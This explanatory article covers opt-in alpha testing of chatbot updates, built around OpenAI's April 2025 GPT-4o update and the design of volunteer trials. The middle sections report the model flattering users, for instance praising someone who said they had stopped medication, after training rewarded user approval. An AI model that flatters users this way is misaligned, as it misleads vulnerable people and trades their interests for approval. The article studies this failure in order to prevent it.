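# Opt-in alpha testing of AI model updates before general release

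## What a model update is and how it is tested before release

Opt-in alpha testing means trying out a new version of an AI chatbot on volunteers before the company releases it to everyone. The volunteers know the version is unreleased because they asked for it, and they tell the company what they notice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed such a phase in May 2025, a week after an update had left ChatGPT flattering its users. Software companies have recruited outside testers for decades, but these testers would be looking for a less familiar kind of fault, because an updated chatbot can give worse advice even if it keeps all its earlier skills.

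A model update is a retrained or adjusted version of a model that replaces the version people already use, often under the same name. While the company is still deciding whether to release it, the update is a candidate model.

### How an update changes behaviour

The chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a computer uses to generate text piece by piece. The company first fits these numbers to an enormous body of text (pre-training), then adjusts them to get a usable assistant (post-training). Updates to ChatGPT involve a new round of post-training.

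According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that round has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on a broad set of good answers, written by people or existing models, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several scoring methods rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. These ratings, called reward signals, separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, but they don't write code that directly sets the model's tone.

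In an invented example, a woman tells the chatbot that she has £12,000 saved, that her planned bakery will lose £4,000 a month for its first five months, and that she wants to resign from her job tomorrow. The older version replies, "You would run about £8,000 short before the shop breaks even. I would hold off resigning until you have covered that." The newer version replies, "What a brave plan! You would run about £8,000 short before the shop breaks even, but you know yourself best, and if your heart is in it, go for it." Both replies get the sum right, but the second is sycophantic, meaning that it puts flattering or agreeing with the user ahead of the truth or her interests.

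In a much simplified example with made-up numbers, two signals score these answers from 0 to 1. One rates the quality of the advice and gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The other predicts whether the user will click "thumbs up" and gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The two tie at *w* = 1/3. Training favours the frank answer by 0.74 to 0.66 at *w* = 0.2, but favours the flattering one by 0.72 to 0.68 at *w* = 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore reverses the result without changing either signal. Adding a third signal for correct arithmetic would not help, since both answers get full marks on it.

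An update is behaviourally sensitive if it is likely to change tone, agreeableness, honesty or emotional manner, whether or not it changes capability. The company's intention is a poor guide to which updates are sensitive. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2025 list more recent knowledge, better mathematics and livelier use of emoji in a single entry for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. It had meant that version only to improve the length of responses. Engineers also tend to test many small adjustments separately and then combine them, so each part of the released version may have looked harmless on its own.

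Users rarely notice when one version of a model replaces another. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year without changing its name. Models also kept their names through updates in 2026. GPT-5.2 Instant became more measured in tone in February, GPT-5.3 Instant began using fewer teaser phrases ("You'll never believe…") in March, and GPT-5.5 Instant began using fewer bullet points in May. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, the API, can sometimes choose a dated version, but models can change there too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes providers changing a model's parameters, safety policies or serving systems while its API address stays the same, and calls the unintended changes that result "behavioral drift".

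Some changes need no retraining. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The same month it mistakenly shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question in one of its settings, and it didn't restore the setting until early February. Testers of the candidate model would miss such a mistake if it happened after testing ended.

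### The usual checks

OpenAI's May 2025 account describes the checks the company ran before a launch. It does not specify the order of the first three, but the test on live users comes after the safety checks.

An offline evaluation tests a model on fixed prompts without live users. Engineers give the old version and the candidate the same questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and compare the scores. The test is repeatable, and no member of the public sees a bad answer. But it covers only what somebody thought to write a prompt for, and a grader that looks for "£8,000" would pass both replies about the bakery. Average scores can also hide failures on particular kinds of task. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts, several times each, to seven models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Database and login code stayed stable across models, while tasks that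 required a strict data format went wrong in several different ways. They ran this small trial by hand and mostly compared models with different names, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is. A related technique called deployment simulation replays past user conversations and has the candidate write the next reply, to estimate how it will behave after release.

Safety evaluations often use fixed prompts as well, but some are launch-blocking, meaning that a single finding can stop a release. In 2025 OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also examined answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block launches. For its most advanced models, it also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological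 weapons, and it used red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A model could pass all of these checks and still be too encouraging about a user's ideas.

In an expert spot check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", staff use the candidate and judge its behaviour. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. They can follow a conversation wherever it goes and notice things no metric measures, which makes this the most promising of the early checks for detecting a change in manner. It is also the hardest to act on, because a few people's impressions look less solid than a conflicting score.

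The next step is a small A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares measured outcomes. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022), from a body that certifies software testers, defines the method as a statistical way to determine which of two systems performs better. With enough users, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in outcome probably comes from the model. But what counts as "better" depends on the measure. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The woman with the bakery might well click "thumbs up" on the reply that tells her to resign, and that click would count in the new version's favour.

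The last check is the staged rollout, in which the company releases the update to a growing share of users and decides at each step whether to widen, hold or withdraw it. The company can watch ordinary use at a larger scale than in any earlier check, and if something goes wrong it can return users to the earlier version (a rollback), as it did with o4-mini. The users in the first step carry the risk. The gaps between steps can be very short. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 went to paying subscribers from 7 October 2026 and to users of the Free and low-cost Go plans from the following day. OpenAI announced both dates together, so the second step looks more like part of a fixed schedule than a decision based on the first.

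### Where an alpha phase differs

An opt-in alpha phase is a period before launch in which users who have chosen to take part use the candidate model and report on it. Its particular contribution is testimony from outsiders. A volunteer who knows that the model is new can write that it has started agreeing with everything, a complaint that a count of clicks would not contain. In a silent A/B test the company does not tell users which version they have, or that there is a test at all, so their behaviour is more natural but they have no occasion to explain it. (Side-by-side comparisons are a partial exception, since the user can see two answers.)

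Other kinds of early access, such as limited previews, can look much like opt-in alpha tests from outside. In a limited preview, the company picks which customers or partners get a model early, often to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced one in June 2026 for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. It kept the model out of ChatGPT until 13 days after the announcement, when it gave paying users access. The preview feedback came from organisations using the API and the coding tool Codex, so it was a poor source of information about how the model discusses personal matters such as divorce.

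A public beta is open to anyone, or to anyone on a given plan, and carries a warning that the product is unfinished. Users may be included without volunteering. In October 2026, OpenAI released a beta feature in Codex that suggests the user's next message, and turned it on by default for Pro subscribers. In staff-only use, employees work with the candidate in their own jobs. This is quick and confidential, but employees know a great deal about chatbots and probably ask them for different things than the public does.

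The existing programmes most similar to an opt-in alpha phase test new features. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, Google opened a limited number of places for testers of its Gemini app in June 2026 and selects among applicants, who fill in a form about their profession and how often they use AI tools. Meta took requests through its assistant, Muse, as Digital Trends' *Meta’s newest AI features aren’t here yet* (2026) reported. Both companies invited people to try additions to an app, such as Meta's video avatar. Asking volunteers whether a familiar assistant has become too agreeable is different, because there is no new feature to direct their attention to the change.

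| Arrangement | Who chooses the users | Do they know? | Comparison group | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in alpha phase | Users volunteer; the company may select among them | Yes | Only if the company keeps some volunteers on the old version | Reports on behaviour before launch |
| Silent A/B test | The company, at random | No | Yes | Measured difference between versions |
| Staged rollout | The company, by plan, region or chance | Sometimes, from release notes | Users still on the old version, comparable only if chance decided who waits | Limiting damage during release |
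| Limited preview | The company, by name | Yes | Usually none | Restricting risky capabilities and testing safeguards |
| Public beta | Users, or the company by default setting | Usually, from the label | Usually none | Finding faults in wide use |
| Staff-only use | The employer | Yes | Usually none | Catching obvious faults early and in private |

### Earlier practice

The terms alpha and beta come from IBM, whose engineers by the 1950s ran an "A" test before announcing a product and a "B" test before manufacturing it. IBM dropped the terms in the 1960s, but other companies kept them and changed their meaning. Alpha testing now usually takes place inside the developer's organisation or on its own systems, while in beta testing outside customers try a nearly finished program. OpenAI's "alpha", in which members of the public try a version close to launch, is nearer to a small beta in this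 sense.

Staged release has an older, different meaning in AI, which is publishing progressively larger versions of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, and held back the larger ones because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the version with 124 million parameters that month, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps gave time to analyse risks and apply findings from smaller models to larger ones. Such research generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI considered evidence in its final decision. It had found no strong sign of misuse, and people in a Cornell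 survey rated the largest model's text barely more credible than the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the procedure was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. Each stage permanently released a larger model to the public, and OpenAI never asked volunteers to compare a new version's manner with the old one's.

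## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the proposal for an alpha phase

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. After this episode, the company first proposed asking volunteers to test updates before general release. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and a longer one on 2 May that describes how it trains and checks its updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before launch, which affects how much volunteers could have added.

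### How OpenAI built and chose the update

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, adjustments to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

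The change OpenAI explained most fully was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. Adding a signal also reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if their settings stay the same. As a hypothetical example, if the main signal has a weight of 1 and a lesser one has 0.5, the main signal has two-thirds of the total weight. Adding a third signal with a weight of 0.5 reduces that share to half. In the bakery example, a shift of about that size made training favour the flattering answer.

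Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, reporting that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the new signal, so it's hard to tell from outside how much that signal contributed to the problem. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

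GPT-4o had also been learning from another kind of user preference, choices between two answers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their preferences in training. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Pre-release versions that relied heavily on it gained little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

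For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations, and then ran A/B tests. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update, had introduced that kind of measurement in 2023.

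Training could make all the candidates more flattering, and the most flattering of them could then win the A/B test. If five candidates differed only in how much they praised the user, the one that praised most would tend to win a test decided by user preference.

### The objection and the decision to launch

HH still had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the New York Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

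OpenAI's account was milder. It said staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing of this update. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Both versions could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal results of the test. Some of the staff would then have had the right diagnosis while the people deciding on the launch had only a vague complaint. Hindsight may also have made the employees' memories more specific, since they spoke to reporters after "sycophancy" had become the public name for the fault, though they are less likely to have misremembered a Slack channel on the subject than a feeling. The newspaper's account is probably more informative on this point, but it relies on a few anonymous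 sources.

Expert testers had warned OpenAI about the update before launch. The company described its choice as whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and a week later it wrote that this had been the wrong call.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned changes to when GPT-4o saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made its responses more proactive. Neowin reported that the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

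Complaints began right away. When somebody asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts a more worrying reported case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI said that, besides praising users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

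OpenAI spent two days watching early use and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon, Fortune reported, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. All users had an older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. The update was therefore in use for up to five days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

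The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form in the default model.

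Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describes the chatbot as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer. HH was in use for only a few days of that period.

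### Why the checks did not stop it

The update generally scored well on offline evaluations, including those for behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's required pre-deployment tests tracked it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

This gap was not technical, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, and such a test is simple in principle. An engineer could give the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. If the model rates the plan much higher when it belongs to the user, it is flattering the user. OpenAI was already working on such tests in April and decided after the rollback that it had to speed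 up the work.

HH had done well on the safety evaluations, but these tested mainly for misuse, and asking whether to quit a job or stop taking medication is not misuse. OpenAI hasn't published HH's scores on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

The A/B test favoured HH, but its measures were too similar to the training signals for it to be an independent check. Engineers had trained the model to give answers that users would approve of, and the test largely measured that same approval. It also measured how often users returned, but that rate doesn't distinguish people who come back because the chatbot solves their problems from people who come back because it flatters them. OpenAI may well have counted an effect of the flattery as a point in HH's favour.

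The expert spot check came closest to preventing the release, because it was the only part of the process that gave OpenAI a reason to stop. It produced no score, and its findings ranged from a vague sense that something was off to, according to the newspaper, a fairly exact description of the fault.

The rollout was too fast to act as a check. OpenAI released the update to all users over about a day and then monitored it for two days, when it was too late to limit the release by pausing the rollout.

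OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy, which it could fix by writing tests. It also overruled a relevant warning, and more tests would not necessarily prevent it from doing so again. An opt-in alpha phase would mostly produce people's impressions in their own words, the kind of evidence that OpenAI already had in April and set aside.

### What OpenAI proposed

The post of 29 April contained a general promise to expand the ways in which users could test models and give direct feedback before deployment. On 2 May OpenAI listed six changes to its process:

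- It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, poor reliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would introduce an additional opt-in alpha phase in some cases.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
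- It would get better at evaluating whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also wrote that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process.

OpenAI described the alpha phase in a single sentence, saying it planned to introduce one "in some cases" to hear from "users interested in giving us direct feedback prior to launch". The company did not specify how many people would take part, for how long, on which updates, or what it would do if they disliked the candidate model. It used stronger language about blocking launches ("we commit").

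The weakest part of the plan may be that it would use an alpha phase only "in some cases." Apart from Altman's post on X, OpenAI did not announce the April update proactively, and it said this was because it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. If it had reserved an alpha phase for updates it expected to matter, it could easily have skipped this one. In the post that gave this explanation, OpenAI also wrote that there is no such thing as a small launch, which would be a good argument for using the phase more widely than it proposed.

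### Would volunteers have objected?

The speed of the public reaction is the main reason to expect that volunteers would have objected to HH if OpenAI had given it to them in mid-April. The people in the A/B test and the people who complained that weekend were using the same model, but only the second group had a way to describe what they saw and post screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and vocal users seem more likely than others to sign up for a test. Volunteers could have attributed it to the update if the model suddenly called them geniuses, and some would have typed in silly business ideas to see what happened.

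But when a product has a very large number of users, a tiny share of them can produce a loud reaction. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 had complained and that a test group had 1,000 randomly chosen members. Then 500 million users would have produced 50,000 complaints, while the test group would most likely have contained nobody who complained. Volunteers are probably more critical than a random group, though nobody knows by how much. The public could also compare replies. Someone who sees one gushing reply may ignore it, but the pattern becomes obvious when many strangers post similar ones. Volunteers who report privately to the company would not see those posts.

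GG is a better test of the proposal than HH because it had some kind of early testing. In its release note of 27 March 2025, OpenAI reported that early testers thought the model seemed to understand the implied intent behind their prompts better. This is the only GPT-4o update in the notes for that month, so it is almost certainly GG. OpenAI didn't identify the testers, who could have been employees, customers or contractors, and a company has little reason to put complaints in a release note. Still, OpenAI had feedback beyond its usual metrics from people who had tried a version that Altman would soon call too sycophantic, and the comments it chose to publish were favourable.

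Some volunteers might even have liked the fault. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it was colder. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Altman also promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". Fortune (2026) later described a small group of devoted users who begged him not to retire the older model, including one who wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. People who care this much about a chatbot's manner have an obvious reason to join a test of it. But they were attached to GPT-4o in general, months after HH was gone, so their attachment is weak evidence of how they would have judged HH.

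At least a few volunteers in a reasonably large group would probably have objected to HH, because its flattery was crude enough for strangers to spot within a weekend. Objections to GG seem much less likely, because it was a smaller change from a version people already knew and remained in use for weeks before Altman publicly called it a problem.

It is more doubtful that the volunteers' objections would have stopped the launch. OpenAI had already heard from Model Behavior and gone ahead, and mixed comments from volunteers would probably also have been outweighed by an A/B test that HH had clearly won. A complaint shared by forty unconnected volunteers would have been harder to dismiss as professional taste than the same complaint from staff. But much of the alpha phase's value depends on a different item in OpenAI's list, the commitment to let qualitative evidence block a release.

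### What happened to the proposal

OpenAI has changed how its models respond to users many times since May 2025. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, with guidance from mental health experts. In early March 2026 it adjusted the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant, describing these as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". It said the update directly reflected user feedback but did not say whether that feedback came before or after release. Its *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 also cover the four changes to conversational style from January to May 2026, described in the previous section. None of these entries mentions an opt-in alpha phase. In the separate *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October 2026, OpenAI announced several betas, but these were for features, such as exchanging text messages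 with an agent.

On 24 September 2025, TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features, reported that a list of "Alpha models" had appeared in ChatGPT with an entry called "Agent with truncation". The site thought OpenAI had switched it on by mistake, and it soon disappeared. Geekflare's *OpenAI Accidentally Rolls Out New AI Agent* described the model behind the entry as a special version of GPT-5 that could browse the web, edit images and run code. The reports are weak evidence of an alpha programme. They suggest that OpenAI used the word "alpha" for some unreleased models, but these were variants of an agent, and neither report mentions volunteers or questions about the model's manner.

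The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026, a much better documented case of early access, also did not rely on volunteers. Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* cited a report that US officials would approve each customer's access.

The release notes don't describe any behaviour update that went through the phase OpenAI proposed, but that doesn't show that no such test took place. Release notes list changes for users and seldom describe how the company tested them, and OpenAI's system cards, which report its safety testing, are for big launches. A few hundred volunteers could have tried a minor update under a confidentiality agreement without leaving any public record. OpenAI also promised the phase only for some cases, so it is difficult to show that the company broke its promise with any particular update.

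The promise about communication is easier to check, and OpenAI has kept it inconsistently. Its June 2025 note on a voice update warned of dips in audio quality and stray sounds resembling adverts or background music. Its notes on the 2026 changes of tone contain no such warnings about the models' behaviour.

The pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

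## Enrolling testers, informing them and assigning them a model

A company that runs an alpha phase must decide whom to invite, what to tell them, and whether to keep some of them on the old version for comparison. These choices largely determine how informative the results are. Fifty complaints about flattery would be much stronger evidence of a problem if the company had told testers only that the model might be new than if it had asked them to look for flattery.

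### Whom to invite and whom to leave out

The choice of testers depends on what the company wants to learn. The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 was a security review. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit it to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the preview, and told the government which partners were taking part. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the partners could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Fortune (2026) noted that President Trump had signed an order that month for a framework that would let companies choose to give the government new models up to 30 days before a broader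 release.

Vetted organisations suit a security review because the company wants a few skilled testers who won't misuse what they find. To test the model's manner with users, the company needs people who ask a chatbot about personal matters such as their marriages and health, and these testers should have the same safeguards as the public will have.

OpenAI's 2024 alpha of Advanced Voice Mode, which let people talk to GPT-4o aloud and interrupt it, was closer to this. Quartz reported that more than 100 outside red teamers had already tested the model's voice abilities in 45 languages. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s highly anticipated Advanced Voice could arrive ‘next week’* (2024) reported that OpenAI planned to begin with a few people, collect their feedback and use it to widen access. On 30 July the company began inviting some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, by email and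 through a message in the app. VentureBeat found it unclear how OpenAI was choosing them. They could ignore the invitation, but All Things How (2024) could find no way for others to request a place. OpenAI announced at the start that it planned to give all Plus subscribers the feature in the autumn, so the feedback was probably more likely to change the pace of the release than to stop it.

The company could recruit alpha testers by putting a notice in the app and accepting anyone who applied, or by inviting a random sample of users. An open notice is quicker, but it attracts people who already have strong feelings about the chatbot.

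Some applicants should not get a place. Minors are the clearest case, though the company may know their age only from a birth date they typed in. People in a mental health crisis are harder to identify. They may not want to disclose the crisis or may not recognise it, since somebody in a manic episode may feel better than ever. Automated screening of past conversations would find some of these people, but it would use very private material for a new purpose. The company could ask applicants to agree to the screening first and warn them that not everyone who applies gets a place. The warning would let the company reject an applicant without telling them that a program had judged them unwell.

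These exclusions are right, but they mean the company will learn almost nothing from the volunteers about the users for whom a flattering model is most dangerous, such as the people who had crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. Those users will all receive the update at launch, so the company has to study the risk to them in other ways, for example with conversations written by clinicians. Some testers will become unwell after they join. The company should have a procedure for returning them to the old version, and it should count each such case as a possible finding about the candidate.

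### Switching the candidate on and off

A company can add the candidate to the menu of models or replace the tester's usual model with it. A menu gives testers more control, but they may try the candidate on riddles and return to the familiar model for important tasks, such as writing to an estranged brother. Replacing the usual model captures more ordinary use, but testers need a visible button for switching back.

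Testers should start with new conversations. A language model tends to continue in the style of the earlier conversation, so a candidate that takes over halfway through a long chat may sound like its predecessor for a while. Many users will reopen old chats after launch, so the company could let testers do the same later in the test and analyze those chats separately.

Whether to give testers memory is a more difficult choice. According to Digital Trends, Advanced Voice Mode could not create new memories or use custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user writes for ChatGPT. HotHardware's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Anticipated Natural Voice Upgrade For ChatGPT* adds that the mode had a daily time limit. Such restrictions are reasonable for an unfinished feature, but they would weaken a test for sycophancy, because OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.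 A model that can draw on six weeks of conversations about the bakery has much more material for flattering the bakery's owner than a model with no record of her.

Full access to memory creates a different problem, because what the candidate stores remains after the test. The candidate might store the note "User has decided to resign", and the old version would then treat that as a fact. One solution is to give the candidate a copy of the tester's memory and ask the tester at the end whether to keep the additions.

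The company also has to decide whether it may train on what testers write. OpenAI trained on Advanced Voice Mode audio only if the user turned on a separate setting, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*. It removed audio from deleted chats within 30 days unless legal or security requirements prevented it. Alpha testers should get a similar separate choice, partly for privacy and partly to keep the test independent. If their ratings became a reward signal, engineers would be training the next candidate to please the people about to judge it, which is roughly what went wrong with the A/B test in April 2025.

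Leaving the test should take one click and require no explanation. The company should still count the people who leave, because their departure changes the average rating. Suppose 1,000 testers would give the candidate an average of 70 points out of 100, but the 200 least satisfied, who average 50, leave before the final survey. The remaining 800 average 75, so the candidate would appear five points better because those 200 ratings are missing.

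### Four ways to assign the model

The company also needs to choose who gets which version. The four main designs support different conclusions:

| Design | Available comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteering, everyone on the new version | None within the test | Some people noticed a particular fault | Whether the old version has the same fault |
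| Volunteers randomised between old and new | Volunteers on each version | The update's effect on volunteers | Its effect on everyone else |
| Invitations to a random sample, refusals recorded | People who accept and people who refuse | How unusual the testers are | The update's effect, unless the company also randomises |
| Silent random assignment of all users | Users on each version | The update's average effect on whatever the company measures | What users would have told the company, and whether they would have agreed to take part |

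Open volunteering is enough for some purposes, such as catching plainly dangerous replies. If a tester sends in a conversation where the candidate model congratulates her for stopping her medication, reviewers can see the danger without a comparison group. Open volunteering is much weaker for judging whether a model has become somewhat warmer or more agreeable.

In a hypothetical example, volunteers give the new version an average of 80 points for satisfaction, while a survey of the general public gives the old version 70. It is tempting to conclude that the update is worth 10 points. But the two groups differ in two ways, since they are different people and they use different models. Let *V* be the score that the volunteers would give the old version. Then

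80 − 70 = (80 − *V*) + (*V* − 70).

The first bracket is the update's effect on volunteers. The second is the volunteers' enthusiasm, meaning how much more they like the old version than the public does. The 10-point difference is compatible with very different values of *V*:

| Volunteers' score for the old version (*V*) | Effect of the update | Volunteers' enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | +7 | +3 |
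| 80 | 0 | +10 |
| 84 | −4 | +14 |

In the last row, the update made the chatbot worse, but the company would still see a 10-point lead. More volunteers on the new version would not help, because even with a million of them the company would know the 80 very precisely but still not know *V*.

The company can find *V* by randomly assigning half the volunteers to the old version. Both halves are then equally enthusiastic on average, so any difference between their scores comes from the model or from chance. With 1,000 people in each half and individual scores that typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the margin of error is a little under two points, which is small enough to distinguish the three rows. The result applies only to volunteers, and the public might react differently.

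Recording refusals gives the company part of this information. Suppose it invites 10,000 users at random and 2,000 accept. If its records show that those 2,000 had given the old version 78 points and the other 8,000 had given it 68, the company knows the testers were unusually keen. If the testers later give the candidate 80, the apparent gain is two points. But part of that gain could come from the pleasure of being chosen, or from another change in the meantime, such as a faster app, so the company would still need some of the people who accepted to stay on the old version.

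The company could get round this indirectly by comparing everyone it invited, including those who refused, with a random group it did not invite. That comparison is fair, provided the invitation doesn't change anyone's opinion. But only a fifth of the invited group used the candidate, so a five-point effect on those users would average out to one point across the group. The company would need about 25 times as many ratings to measure the effect as precisely as it could by randomising the people who accepted.

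Silent random assignment avoids the bias of enthusiastic volunteers and gives the best estimate of an update's average effect on all users. But OpenAI used random assignment in April 2025, and users preferred HH, the version it then launched. Satisfaction can be a poor measure even when assignment is random, so a randomised alpha phase should also compare other measures, such as the share of testers on each version who report that the model agreed with something they knew to be wrong.

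### What to tell the testers

In a blinded test, participants do not know which version they have. Volunteers who know they have the old version may feel left out and rate it lower, and those who know they have the new one may rate it higher because it is new. The company can tell all volunteers that they have an even chance of getting either version.

The company also has to decide whether to tell testers what it is worried about. Testers who read "this version may flatter you" will look for flattery and will probably find some in replies that were merely polite. Uninformed testers behave more normally but may accept compliments without thinking about them. In another example with made-up numbers, 4% of uninformed testers report excessive flattery on the old version and 10% on the new. After a warning, the figures rise to 22% and 30%. A company with no comparison group would see only the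 30% and might cancel a reasonable update. With a comparison group, it would see a gap of eight points instead of six and reach much the same conclusion as it would have without the warning.

A warning also changes what people type, and the comparison group does not correct for this. Testers looking for flattery will propose absurd businesses to provoke it, and they may stop asking for advice they intend to follow. Those real requests would then be missing from both groups.

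A reasonable compromise is to tell testers about the test without naming the suspected fault. The invitation could explain that for three weeks the tester may have an unreleased version, that its tone, accuracy and advice could be better or worse than usual, and that the company will explain more at the end. In the final survey, the company would first ask what, if anything, seemed different, then ask about flattery, and finally ask testers which version they thought they had. If about half guess correctly, the blinding worked. If nearly everyone does, the change in manner is obvious to users, which the company would also want to know.

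The staff who read the reports should not know which version each tester used either. In April 2025, people at OpenAI had to interpret a vague complaint about HH when they already knew it had won the A/B test. Removing the version labels before anyone sorts the comments takes almost no effort.

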